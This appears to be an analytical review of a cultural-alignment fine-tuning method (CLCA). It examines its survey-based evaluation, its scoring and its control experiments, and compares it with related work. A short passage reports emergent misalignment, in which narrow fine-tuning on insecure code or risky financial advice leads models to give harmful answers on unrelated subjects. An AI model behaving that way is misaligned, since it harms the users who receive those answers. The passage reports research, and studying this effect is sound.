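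The right-hand side of the first expression does not include the label, so the student is never trained to choose a courteous reply after reading a rule about courtesy.

### The adapter settings, and an unanswered question

Both tasks train the same LoRA adapter, which has rank 4 and changes only the query and value projections, two of the matrices in each attention layer. Attention lets a model use earlier words when it processes the current one. The query projection helps determine which earlier words it uses, and the value projection determines what information it takes from them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter adds about 1.7 million weights to the model's 8 billion, or 0.02%.

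Liu and colleagues trained the Llama and Mistral students for three passes over the data and the Qwen students for one. They chose these settings after trying both one and three passes, as well as three learning rates. They also used a dropout of 0.5, which randomly blocks half of the adapter's inputs at each training step and makes it harder to memorise a small dataset.

Liu and colleagues report an odd value for alpha, a LoRA parameter. LoRA normally multiplies its added matrices by alpha divided by their rank. The reported alpha of 0.1 would give a factor of 0.025, whereas Wang and colleagues' settings give a factor of 2. Either the training was unusually gentle or the figure is a misprint, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which.

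More importantly, the paper does not make clear whether each country had its own adapter. It gives separate results for each country under a single model name, which would fit either five adapters or one trained on all the conversations.

If each culture had its own adapter, the Japanese one would train on 69 conversations, or about 17 batches per pass at a batch size of 8, not counting the labels. A single shared adapter would train on about 127 batches per pass, but it would have to learn five sets of manners and use the prompt to determine which one applies. Training on British or Mexican scenes could then account for part of any improvement in its match with the Japanese survey, perhaps because role-play of any kind makes the student better at answering in character. Separate adapters would allow a direct test of this, by giving the Japanese questions to the Mexican adapter.

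### One conversation, line by line

The shopping-mall scene is an example of what the student receives. It has six lines, about half the average length. The guard, Li Wei, speaks first, calling Zhang Qi "sir" and asking whether he is looking for something. The label is just "Offering help". Li's question is slightly artificial because the shared setting already mentions that a tourist needs a restroom, and the guard's supposedly private goal includes Zhang's name and what he wants. Giving the two copies of the teacher separate knowledge therefore achieves nothing in this scene.

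Zhang asks where the restroom is, and the label records that he wants directions. Li gives them, again with a "sir", and the label describes him as polite and efficient. Zhang thanks him and goes to look, and the label describes this as polite thanks and an intention to follow the directions. So far the labels add almost nothing to the dialogue, which could also take place in an English mall.

Li's offer to escort Zhang is the only line with a cultural label, a note that attributes the offer to Chinese courtesy toward an older man. The note makes an unspoken custom explicit, but there are other possible explanations. Li is a security guard whose job includes helping visitors, and Zhang is a tourist who might get lost. The offer could also come from how developers train models like Llama to be helpful assistants, which tend to offer more help after answering a question.

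Zhang then thanks Li for his help and leaves. The label is "Politeness and appreciation", but Zhang has also turned down an offer without saying no. Declining indirectly, so that nobody loses face, is arguably the most norm-governed thing either man does. The label doesn't cover it, so the student can learn it only by imitating this scene and others like it.

Six short lines therefore contain both kinds of teaching. The student model learns indirect refusal from behaviour alone, and learns respect for older people from a sentence that states the custom and names the country. About 2,500 labels describe what Chinese, Mexican or British custom expects, and some come close to stating what people there value, although this mixture is still less explicit than CulturePark, a rival method that builds its dialogues around survey questions. If the student's answers move towards the Chinese survey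 answers after this training, it may have picked up norms from the dialogue, or it may have learned from the labels that Chinese people respect their elders.

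## Survey tests across seven models and three model families

Liu and colleagues gave seven student models part of the World Values Survey before and after training to test whether the training had changed their stated values. The models came from three families: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B from Meta; Qwen2.5 7B, 1.5B and 0.5B from Alibaba; and Mistral 7B from Mistral. On average, the answers of six of the seven moved closer to the survey's results. The gains range from negligible to substantial, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement has to do with culture.

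### The questions and the personas

The questions come from the survey's seventh wave, in which interviewers questioned 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to Czolgowski and Iyasele. Liu and colleagues used one of its 13 categories, social values, norms and stereotypes, because it is closest to the topics of the training conversations. That category has 44 questions, including the one about greater respect for authority.

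About 20 of the 44 questions are almost certainly two-way choices. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked from the same list and removed 20 questions that people answer by mentioning or not mentioning an item, which left 24 in this category. The 20 cover the qualities children should learn at home and the groups a respondent would not want as neighbours. Human respondents see the child qualities as a list and may pick up to five, but the students answered about each quality separately and could pick any number.

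For each country, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 real respondents at random and turned their demographic details into persona prompts. Each model had to reply with only the number of an answer option, and gave 220,000 answers in total. The student models answered the same prompts before and after training. They also tested a culture prompt, which names only the country.

### Two ways of scoring the answers

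The main score is KL divergence, which compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. For one country it is

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} P_i(k)\,\log\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_i(k)},$$

where $M$ is the number of questions, $P_i(k)$ is the share of the model's answers to question $i$ that went to option $k$, and $Q_i(k)$ is the share of people who chose that option. Zero is a perfect match.

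Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no. If the model answers yes for 90% of its personas, its score on that question is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116.$$

If it answers yes for 80%, the score is about 0.026. If it answers yes for everyone, the score is 0.357.

A model could get the overall split right while giving each answer to the wrong people, so Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy at the level of the individual:

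$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{in} = y_{in}].$$

Here $N$ is the number of personas, $\hat{y}_{in}$ is the model's answer to question $i$ as persona $n$, and $y_{in}$ is the real respondent's answer. The bracketed term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

One score can improve while the other gets worse. In the example, a model that answers yes for everyone agrees with 70% of people but has a poor KL score. A model that answers yes for a random 70% of personas has a perfect KL score but agrees with only 58% of people. An improvement on both scores is therefore more convincing than an improvement on only one.

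Liu and colleagues count a refusal as an extra answer option that is always wrong. If no respondent chose that option, $Q_i(k)$ is zero, and a single refusal would make the KL score infinite. They must have corrected for this, but they don't explain how. The correction could matter a lot. For instance, if they gave refusals a share of 0.1% in the human data, a model that matched people perfectly except for refusing 5% of the time would score about 0.15, which is more than any of the students improved on average.

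### What changed after training

| Student | KL before | KL after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Countries with a worse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.511 | 31.6% | 39.7% | none |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.608 | 29.8% | 31.5% | UK |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.593 | 32.8% | 32.9% | Mexico |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.488 | 44.1% | 43.4% | China, UK |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 | 32.1% | 36.5% | UK |
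| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 | 32.7% | 37.0% | none |
| Mistral 7B | 0.608 | 0.603 | 32.7% | 33.7% | Mexico |

Llama 3.1 8B, the largest Llama tested, gained by far the most. The two smaller Qwen models made moderate gains, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B made small ones, and Mistral's score barely changed. The largest Qwen got slightly worse, so model size doesn't explain the pattern.

On both scores, Llama 3.1 8B after training was further from the survey results for these five countries than Qwen2.5 7B was before training. For Llama 3.2 3B, the culture prompt gave much of the benefit of training, bringing the KL score to 0.614, compared with 0.608 for CLCA.

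Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 0.09, from 0.601 to 0.511. In the example above, a change of that size is the difference between answering yes 90% of the time and 80% of the time. But it reflects a smaller change in answers when a model is far from the target, as all of these models were. For example, if a model mostly picks the answer to a two-option question that only 30% of people give, a score of 0.601 means it picks that answer 83% of the time, and 0.511 means it does so 79% of the time. The real scores are averages over 44 questions, so a model may match people well on some and very badly on others.

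For another sense of scale, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) reports the KL divergence between pairs of countries on 143 survey questions. It was 0.07 for the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.44 for Germany and Iran. Every student's average in the CLCA test is above 0.44, both before and after training. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it suggests that the trained models still answered very differently from the people they were imitating.

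Liu and colleagues checked their results with Jensen–Shannon distance, a related measure that treats the two distributions symmetrically. The same six students improved, but the ranking changed. The trained Qwen2.5 0.5B came first at 0.410, ahead of the untrained Qwen2.5 7B at 0.427. The evidence that most students improved is therefore stronger than the evidence about which of them is closest to the survey.

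### Differences between countries

The KL score improved in 29 of the 35 comparisons across seven student models and five countries. Averaged over the students, it fell by 0.055 for Germany, 0.034 for China, 0.032 for Mexico, 0.027 for Japan and only 0.005 for the UK. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences between countries, since the UK had the most conversations and Germany the second fewest.

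The large German gain doesn't fit well with the idea that CLCA corrects a Western tilt. If that were the main effect, China, Japan and Mexico should have gained more than Germany. Before training, the students showed little Western tilt on this test. They were closest to Mexico on average, and about as far from Germany as from China.

One possible reason is that the KL score depends on how divided people's answers are, as well as on any values the model has. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave an American census survey to 43 models and found that their answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. When the order was randomised, the answers moved towards an even spread over the options, whatever the model's size or training data, so the models seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers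 were most evenly spread. A similar effect could make the models look closer to Mexico than to Germany even if none of them had Mexican values.

The scores also cannot show whether the students became better at telling countries apart, because answering such questions better in general could raise the match with all five countries.

### Were the untrained models just bad at surveys?

The accuracy figures suggest that this happened to some extent. If 20 of the questions have two options and the other 24 have at most five, then someone choosing at random would agree with respondents at least 33.6% of the time:

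$$\frac{20 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 24 \times \tfrac{1}{5}}{44} \approx 0.336.$$

Six of the seven untrained student models did worse than that. After training, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B were still below it, and Mistral had only just reached it.

A model can do worse than chance for reasons that may have nothing to do with culture, such as refusing to answer, replying with something that isn't one of the options, or favouring an option that few people choose. Liu and colleagues don't report each student's refusal rate or a score for random guessing. Tan and colleagues, who tested three of the same models with persona prompts, found that a few models refused up to 6.66% of the time, and that fine-tuning on survey answers greatly reduced or eliminated the refusals. Training on conversations might have the same effect.

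Qwen2.5 7B was the only student model that scored well above chance before CLCA, and the only one that did not improve. This pattern would be expected if CLCA mainly made models better at answering surveys, although a single model is weak evidence. Control experiments with other training material are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that any fine-tuning would have worked as well, but they don't rule out that part of the gain came from better survey-taking.

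### Transfer across students, teachers and languages

Liu and colleagues present CLCA as a method that works across models, and their tests support some senses of this claim more strongly than others.

The best supported claim is that the method works on more than one model, since six of the seven improved on average, with improvements in all three families. Mistral adds very little to this evidence, though, so the case for generality rests mostly on Llama and Qwen. The researchers also don't say how they chose the training settings. If they chose them by comparing scores on the same survey questions, the reported results somewhat overstate the improvement, which matters most for the smallest gains.

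Conversations written by a model from one family can help a student from another. The main test provides some evidence, since Llama 3.1 70B also wrote the training data for the four Qwen and Mistral students, and two of them clearly improved. Liu and colleagues also tried a different teacher, Qwen2.5 32B, with Llama 3.1 8B as the student. The KL score fell from 0.601 to 0.562 and accuracy rose from 31.6% to 34.9%, a little under half the gains from the Llama teacher. They attribute the difference to a smaller dataset after filtering and to lower quality, including conversations that mixed languages. That is plausible, but one student and one alternative teacher are too few to show whether Llama was a better teacher in general or just a better match for a Llama student.

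Training in English also shifts answers in other languages. GPT-4 translated the questions and prompts into the main languages of China, Germany, Mexico and Japan, and all the students except Mistral answered them. All six improved on both scores. The KL score fell by 0.015 for Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy also rose by 11.9 percentage points. On average, the KL score fell by 0.042, almost exactly as much as it did for the same models and countries in English. Individual models were much less consistent between English and translation. Llama 3.2 1B gained more than twice as much in translation as in English, while Qwen2.5 1.5B gained less than a third as much.

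This is good evidence that the effect isn't tied to English wording. It is harder to say whether values carried over, because the students replied with a number in every language, and a habit of choosing certain numbers would transfer between languages as easily as an attitude would. The translations are another weakness, since respondents answered official versions of the questionnaire and GPT-4's wording may differ in ways that affect the answers. Libovický also started with machine translation, but had native speakers correct the results with the official versions at hand.

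### How stable are survey scores?

Several studies have found that small models' survey answers depend heavily on how the question is presented, which can make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. In the most relevant study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models, five of them CLCA students, 62 questions from the same wave of the survey. They asked each question in its original form and in 11 altered versions, with changes such as typos, paraphrases and reversed answer options, and repeated every version 25 times.

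All nine models favoured the last option in the list. The bias was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last instead of first. The two largest models reproduced their original answers exactly in over half of cases, while Llama 3.2 1B did so in fewer than 5%. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the share of responses without a substantive answer, including "don't know", often exceeded 30%. The study used no persona prompts, so these rates may not apply to the CLCA test.

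Persona prompts and fine-tuning do not seem to remove this bias, however. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared persona prompts with adapters fine-tuned to represent particular groups. With both methods, reversing the answer options shifted the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because both inherited the bias from the underlying model.

Larger models have the problem too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions, reversing the scale or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

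Liu and colleagues tested CLCA with the same wording before and after training, so a student's bias towards the last option cannot by itself create an improvement if it is equally strong both times. This is a strength of the design, and much of the literature on unstable scores therefore doesn't count directly against the result. But fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the bias. If a student came to favour the last option less, its answers could move closer to the survey results without it learning anything about Germany or Japan.

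Nguyen and Ahmad's data give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Their twelve models include four CLCA students. The noise from rewording and random sampling exceeded the spread between models on 70% of the questions for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 50% for Llama 3.1 8B, 40% for Mistral 7B and 20% for Qwen2.5 7B. The two noisiest of the four gained the most from CLCA, and the steadiest got worse. Four models are far too few to establish a connection, and most of the ten survey items in that study fall outside CLCA's category. The two steadiest items, on respect for authority and what children should learn, fall inside it, so CLCA may have used some of the more reliable parts of the survey.

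Survey results also depend on how a model picks each word of its answer. When Libovický had a version of Mistral 7B reason before answering, its KL divergence from American respondents was 1.95 if it always took the most probable next word and 0.26 if it sampled at random. That gap is many times larger than any effect of CLCA, and the CLCA paper doesn't mention which method the students used. Agreement between measures also varied by model. KL and the squared difference between average answers ranked the set-ups almost identically for Mistral (a rank correlation of 0.93) but agreed only loosely for Llama 3 (0.39).

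Libovický's study also measured how far models reproduce the connections between people's answers to different questions, which neither of CLCA's scores can detect. For example, someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society is more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral set-up with the excellent KL score of 0.26 was much further from people on this measure than any two of the human populations were from each other, because its answers were too strongly correlated. A student could therefore match people's answers to each question separately and still combine them in ways that few real people do.

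### Missing repeats and replications

Liu and colleagues report one result per student, with no repeated training runs, confidence intervals or significance tests. The 220,000 answers only partly make up for this. A thousand personas are enough to estimate the share choosing an option to within about three percentage points, but their answers all come from a single trained model, and training again with a different random seed could produce a different one. If each student had an independent 50% chance of improving with training, six or more of the seven would still improve about 6% of the time.

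The gain for Llama 3.1 8B is probably not due to chance, since it appeared in all five countries and again in translation. Mistral's gain of 0.005 and Qwen2.5 7B's loss of 0.006 could be. Confidence intervals are easy to compute, and Tan and colleagues report them for their own fine-tuned models by resampling their test results 2,000 times. These intervals capture variation in the test questions and personas, but not between training runs.

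The student models are also small, and all date from 2024. Larger models tend to answer surveys more consistently, so a test on them would be easier to interpret, but they might also have less to gain. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Newer work tends to compare other methods. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on survey data, with further runs on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and compared the result with six other approaches, none of them CLCA. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) fine-tuned models for individual countries on six existing cultural resources, drawn from survey answers, synthetic questions and answers, and human ratings.

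The choice of survey also limits the result, because the respondents answered between 2017 and 2022 and opinion may have changed since. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) acknowledges this about the same data but notes that they are still among the most recent and comprehensive available. Liu and colleagues also tested only one category of questions. Khan and colleagues found that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, so better answers about neighbours and child-rearing might not extend to religion or politics, let alone to how the model behaves in conversation.

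Closing several of these gaps would take little compute. Liu and colleagues needed three to four hours per country to question their largest student models on a single graphics card, so scoring five training runs of Llama 3.1 8B would take roughly 75 to 100 hours. Reversing the answer options for half of the personas would add no time, and *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving language models questionnaires, can make such changes automatically.

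## Control experiments on what causes the change

Almost any further training shifts a model's stated attitudes a little. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports significant changes on two political questionnaires after fine-tuning, even though adapters alter very few weights. A better survey score after CLCA therefore doesn't show that the role-play conversations caused the improvement. To test whether they did, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, the student model that had improved most, on other material and asked it the same survey questions. They also trained it on separate parts of the CLCA data.

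| Training material | KL | Accuracy | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% | |
| Full CLCA | 0.511 | 39.7% | |
| GSM8K mathematics | 0.590 | 32.9% | Any fine-tuning helps |
| MathChat | 0.582 | 32.6% | Conversational format helps |
| Longer MathChat | 0.604 | 31.6% | Longer conversations help |
| Conversations about Wikipedia culture pages | 0.601 | 32.4% | Cultural facts help |
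| Role-play about cultural facts | 0.613 | 31.5% | The style of role-play helps |
| CLCA dialogue only | 0.570 | 34.5% | Labels are unnecessary |
| CLCA intent labels only | 0.604 | 31.2% | Dialogue is unnecessary |
| CLCA without filtering | 0.564 | 36.1% | Filtering is unnecessary |

### Mathematics and cultural facts

One control kept CLCA's settings, characters and private goals but replaced the conversations with material from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. A training example might describe a tourist looking for a restroom in a shopping mall, then give the answer to a math problem. The KL score fell by only 0.011, even though the names, ages, occupations and places all remained. Local names and settings therefore do little when they are just background.

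Training on MathChat, which adds follow-up questions to each problem, lowered the KL score by 0.019. Its conversations were about half as long as CLCA's, so Liu and colleagues also joined random pairs of them. With these longer conversations, the gain disappeared. They conclude that length makes no difference. But the two versions of MathChat had the same kind of content, and their scores differed by 0.022. With one training run for each, that gap roughly indicates how much a score can vary for reasons unrelated to culture. The full CLCA gain of 0.090 is four times as large, so it is hard to dismiss as this kind of variation.

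The gain from dialogue alone is easier to doubt. Liu and colleagues describe no intent labels for the control datasets, so the fair comparison is with the student trained only on CLCA's dialogue. Its KL score fell by 0.031, and training on MathChat produced nearly two-thirds of that drop. The difference is clearer in accuracy, which rose by 2.9 percentage points with CLCA's dialogue and 1.0 with MathChat.

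Two more controls used cultural facts. In the first, GPT-4 wrote 200 conversations from paragraphs of Wikipedia pages such as "Culture of Mexico". This dataset was less than half the size of CLCA's, and training on it left the KL score unchanged. In the second, Llama 3.1 70B played the same pairs of characters as before, but each character's goal was to share facts about something like Kung Pao chicken or the Heinerfest, a German festival. With two conversations per pair, this dataset was probably larger than CLCA's. After training on it, the student's KL score rose to 0.613.

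This role-play control is the most informative of the five because it changes only the subject and keeps the same teacher, characters and writing style. It is good evidence that the student needs conversations in which people deal with each other, and that chatty text from a larger Llama model is not enough.

This control is weaker evidence that cultural knowledge doesn't help, because its topics were food, holidays, dances and music, which have little to do with whether mothers should work or children should be obedient. A harder test would use conversations that state facts about conduct, such as how people in Japan refuse an invitation. There would be little reason to use role-play if those conversations worked as well.

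### What the dialogue and the labels each contribute

Liu and colleagues repeated the split between dialogue and labels on four smaller student models. The table gives KL scores, and the last column shows how much of the full gain came from dialogue alone.

| Student | Untrained | Labels only | Dialogue only | Both | Share from dialogue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.570 | 0.511 | 34% |
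| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.620 | 0.608 | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.593 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.596 | 0.552 | none |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.573 | 0.550 | 0.532 | 58% |

Labels alone made four of the five students slightly worse. If the students were simply learning from the labels that, say, Chinese people respect their elders, and could use that knowledge in the survey, the labels should have helped without any dialogue.

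Adding labels to dialogue improved both accuracy and KL over dialogue alone in all five student models, which is unlikely to be luck. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The two small Qwen models were trained on the same data with the same settings, yet dialogue alone did nothing for one and gave more than half the gain for the other. I see no pattern by model size or family, and each model was trained only once, so random variation between runs may explain much of the difference.

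The pattern fits the theory that instruction adds something to imitation, but the amount of training could also explain it. There are roughly 6,600 labels and only 1,018 versions of the conversations, so the combined run probably involves far more updates to the adapter than training on the dialogue alone. Extra updates on labels alone didn't help, but extra passes over the dialogue might have. Liu and colleagues could test this by pairing the dialogue with a neutral second task of the same size, such as summarising each line.

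Another useful control would keep generic labels like "Offering help" and drop the roughly 2,500 that mention culture. If the benefit disappeared, the stated customs would be its cause, and CLCA would be closer to training on explicit value statements than Liu and colleagues intend.

Filtering also made a large difference. Training on the unfiltered data gave only about 40% of the full gain, although that data should contain around four times as many conversations. GPT-4 filtered for both writing and cultural fit, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The student is partly learning GPT-4's idea of each country if cultural fit matters most, but the filter may just be removing repetitive endings if the writing does.

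Liu and colleagues also tested anthropological prompting, which involves no training and asks the model to reason before each answer. Llama 3.1 8B's KL score fell to 0.569, almost exactly the score after training on dialogue alone. This shows that KL can improve by 0.03 without the model learning anything new. However, Llama's accuracy also fell, to 30.4%, and the test used only 50 personas per country. The same prompt made Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B worse on both scores, so it is not a serious alternative to CLCA.

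### The missing controls

All five control datasets lack social interaction, while the CLCA data has both social interaction and cultural adaptation. The comparison can therefore show that social interaction matters, but not that cultural adaptation does.

A direct test would be to train on ordinary social dialogue, using the original Sotopia scenes without localised characters or country descriptions. Liu and colleagues report no such run. Training on conversations between people who want different things might bring a model's answers closer to human ones in every country. For example, most people in all five countries probably say that family is very important in their lives. A student model that became more likely to give that answer would improve its score for every country without learning anything about China or Mexico.

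They also report no test in which a student model trains on one country's conversations and then answers as people from another. If Mexican conversations improved the match with Japanese people's answers as much as Japanese conversations did, the method would be teaching something general. If each set worked best for its own country, that would be strong evidence that the model was learning about particular cultures.

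*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier CLCA paper, reports this kind of test on a different method. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained separate adapters on survey data for ten cultures, then tested each adapter on judging offensive text from all ten. With Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters showed no clear advantage on their own cultures, but the share of invalid responses fell from 21.2% to 10.8%. They conclude that the training improved the model's ability to follow instructions without necessarily improving its grasp of cultural values.

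That result doesn't apply directly to CLCA, since the training data and the test were different. But it comes from the same student model that gives CLCA its best result, and it shows that training on cultural data can have effects that are not specific to the culture. Until someone runs the same test on CLCA, a general shift towards human-like answers remains a possible explanation for much of the gain.

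### Survey data in the teacher's instructions

The test is not fully independent of the training data, because the Inglehart–Welzel phrases in the teacher's instructions derive from WVS answers. According to *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*, a version of the Inglehart–Welzel map exists for the survey's seventh wave, so the instructions and the test may draw on the same interviews.

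Tao and colleagues list the ten items behind the map. Most, such as trust in other people and the justifiability of abortion, fall outside the category that Liu and colleagues tested. The two inside it are respect for authority and an autonomy index, which combines answers about four qualities that children might learn: independence, determination, religious faith and obedience. The World Values Survey's *Wave 7 Master Survey Questionnaire* places all five of these questions in the tested category, so the direct overlap is about five questions out of 44.

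The indirect overlap is larger. Countries with traditional values on the map tend to differ from secular ones on many related matters, and the tested category also includes questions about the importance of religion, homosexual neighbours and women as political leaders. A phrase like "moderately traditional" could help a model guess the answers to all of them.

Still, the map's two axes explain only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten items, and CLCA reduces each country's position to a few words. Germany and the UK have identical map phrases, yet the average German gain was about ten times the British one. The role-play about cultural facts was generated the same way, presumably with the same descriptions, and the student trained on it got worse. The phrases evidently don't influence everything the teacher writes, though they are unlikely to have much bearing on a conversation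 about chicken.

The overlap matters little if the goal is only a model that matches the survey better, but it matters more for the claim that the student's values change because it learns from conduct. Adding the same phrases to an untrained student's persona prompt would show how much effect they have without the conversations. Generating the conversations without the phrases would be a stronger test, but it would take more work.

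### Training on news and scripture

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, had already examined how different kinds of text shift a model's values. They tested mT5, a small multilingual model, in 13 languages before and after further training on news, Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. They used 237 WVS questions that Arora and colleagues had rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences with two possible answers, such as whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work.

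Training on just 2,000 sentences of news or Wikipedia changed between 7% and 35% of the answers, depending on the languages involved. Training on the religious texts changed between 9% and 43%. Among the news sources, Reuters tended to cause more changes than the left-leaning New Yorker or the right-leaning Fox News. For a given test language, answers to the same questions tended to change regardless of the language of the training text. Choenni and colleagues suggest, based on these findings, that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of the shifts.

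They write that training on the Bible or Quran mostly moved answers closer to human data, but their detailed results are more mixed. The correlation with survey answers rose in only 55 of 104 comparisons. With both texts, the model's German answers moved closer to those of people in Germany, while its Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese answers moved away from those of people in Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam.

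In CLCA's controls, the KL score can stay the same even when many individual answers change, because the changes can cancel out. The student trained on Wikipedia conversations may therefore have changed a good deal without getting any closer to people's answers. Changing a model's stated values is easy, so CLCA's more interesting result is that they usually moved toward people's answers.

### Narrow training that changes broader attitudes

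Research on topics other than culture lends general support to CLCA's assumption that training on conduct can change stated values. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which CLCA uses, generally establishes a model's values, and that later training on human preferences rarely realigns them.

The most dramatic evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven. They found that a model's internal activations before the narrow training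 could help predict its later answers, which fits the idea that such training draws on associations the model already has.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on small sets of ordinary questions and answers, which are closer to courtesy in a shopping mall than dangerous financial advice is. One set contained 100 questions about music, answered in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country. Another had the same questions, answered in the voice of a progressive fan of pop, indie and hip-hop. The two models moved in opposite political directions on subjects that the training never mentioned.

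CLCA lacks a control that trains two versions of a model on opposed datasets. If fine-tuning only had a general effect, both versions would have moved the same way. Graham and colleagues also trained models on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions. The right- and left-leaning versions again moved apart, while answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Even the balanced version moved somewhat to the right of the original model, so a shift can appear without any intended slant.

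They also put five training examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. This reproduced most of the shift on economics, but for the right-leaning data it reproduced little of the shift on other subjects. Fine-tuning can therefore have effects that examples in a prompt do not, which is encouraging for CLCA. But the effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, which is still larger than any CLCA student.

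Fine-tuning on opposed datasets doesn't always move models in opposite directions. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Both moved away from the original model in similar ways, with no clear political direction, although Terry had expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. The original model gave the same rating at least 95% of the time on eight of nine political questions, while both fine-tuned models gave much more varied answers. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions in general, or may have become less coherent.

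A similar change could improve CLCA's KL score for every country at once. People disagree on most survey questions, so more varied answers will often score better whether or not the model has learned anything about the country. The accuracy results weaken this explanation, but only for the full method. Choosing at random among the answer options in the World Values Survey questionnaire would give roughly 36% accuracy. The student trained on dialogue alone scored below that, at 34.5%. With full CLCA it reached 39.7%, somewhat more than random variety alone would be likely to produce.

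## Experiments that train on explicit values or norms

The main alternative to CLCA trains a model on what people say they value. If most survey respondents in a country agree that work should come before leisure, the researcher turns that answer into training examples and the model learns to give it. The answers come from real people rather than from a larger model's simulation of them, and anyone can check an example against the survey. However, the model may learn to state a value without acting on it, such as by saying that family comes first but still giving the same advice as before.

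### From survey answers to training examples

CultureLLM, published in 2024, was one of the first methods of this kind. It pairs World Values Survey questions with a culture's average answers, uses GPT-4 to reword the questions many times, and fine-tunes a separate model for each culture. The resulting examples differ mainly in wording.

To get more varied material from surveys, some of the same researchers then had GPT-3.5 play two people from different cultures discussing a survey question (*CulturePark*; Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024). One is always Lily, an English speaker, and the other comes from one of eight cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish or Turkish. The conversations started from about 4,100 questions and answers from the WVS and Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys.

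One conversation is about whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. The prompt gives Abdul, the Arabic character, his culture's survey answer and tells him to keep to it. Without this instruction, his opinions contradicted those of real respondents. Further prompts ask him whether he agrees with Lily, what other reasons he has, and whether anything else in his culture relates to the question.

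Up to this point the method looks a lot like CLCA, but the student model never trains on the 41,000 dialogues. Instead, the researchers extract opinions from the dialogues, such as that Arabs treat their parents' happiness as their own success. They discard near-duplicates and opinions that are off-topic or contradict the survey. The student then trains on a question paired with an answer such as "Strongly agree", followed by a sentence about respect for parents.

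CulturePark simulates conversations but trains the model on explicit value statements. The simulated speakers, Abdul and Lily, are there to come up with reasons. If Abdul politely avoids contradicting Lily, that behavior never appears in the training data.

The conversations seem to produce better statements than direct prompting does. Li and colleagues also asked GPT models to list ten reasons for each survey answer, with no dialogue. Models trained on these lists did worse at detecting harmful text in Chinese, Korean and Turkish than models trained on statements from the conversations, even when GPT-4 wrote the lists and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations.

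### CulturePark's results, and a later retest

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3.5 for each of eight cultures and ran three kinds of test. In one, on content moderation, the models judged whether 48,895 texts were hateful, offensive, biased or spam. They beat GPT-4 on five cultures and came close on the other three. In another, the models answered the 24 questions of Hofstede's values questionnaire, and their results were closer to his published country scores than those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

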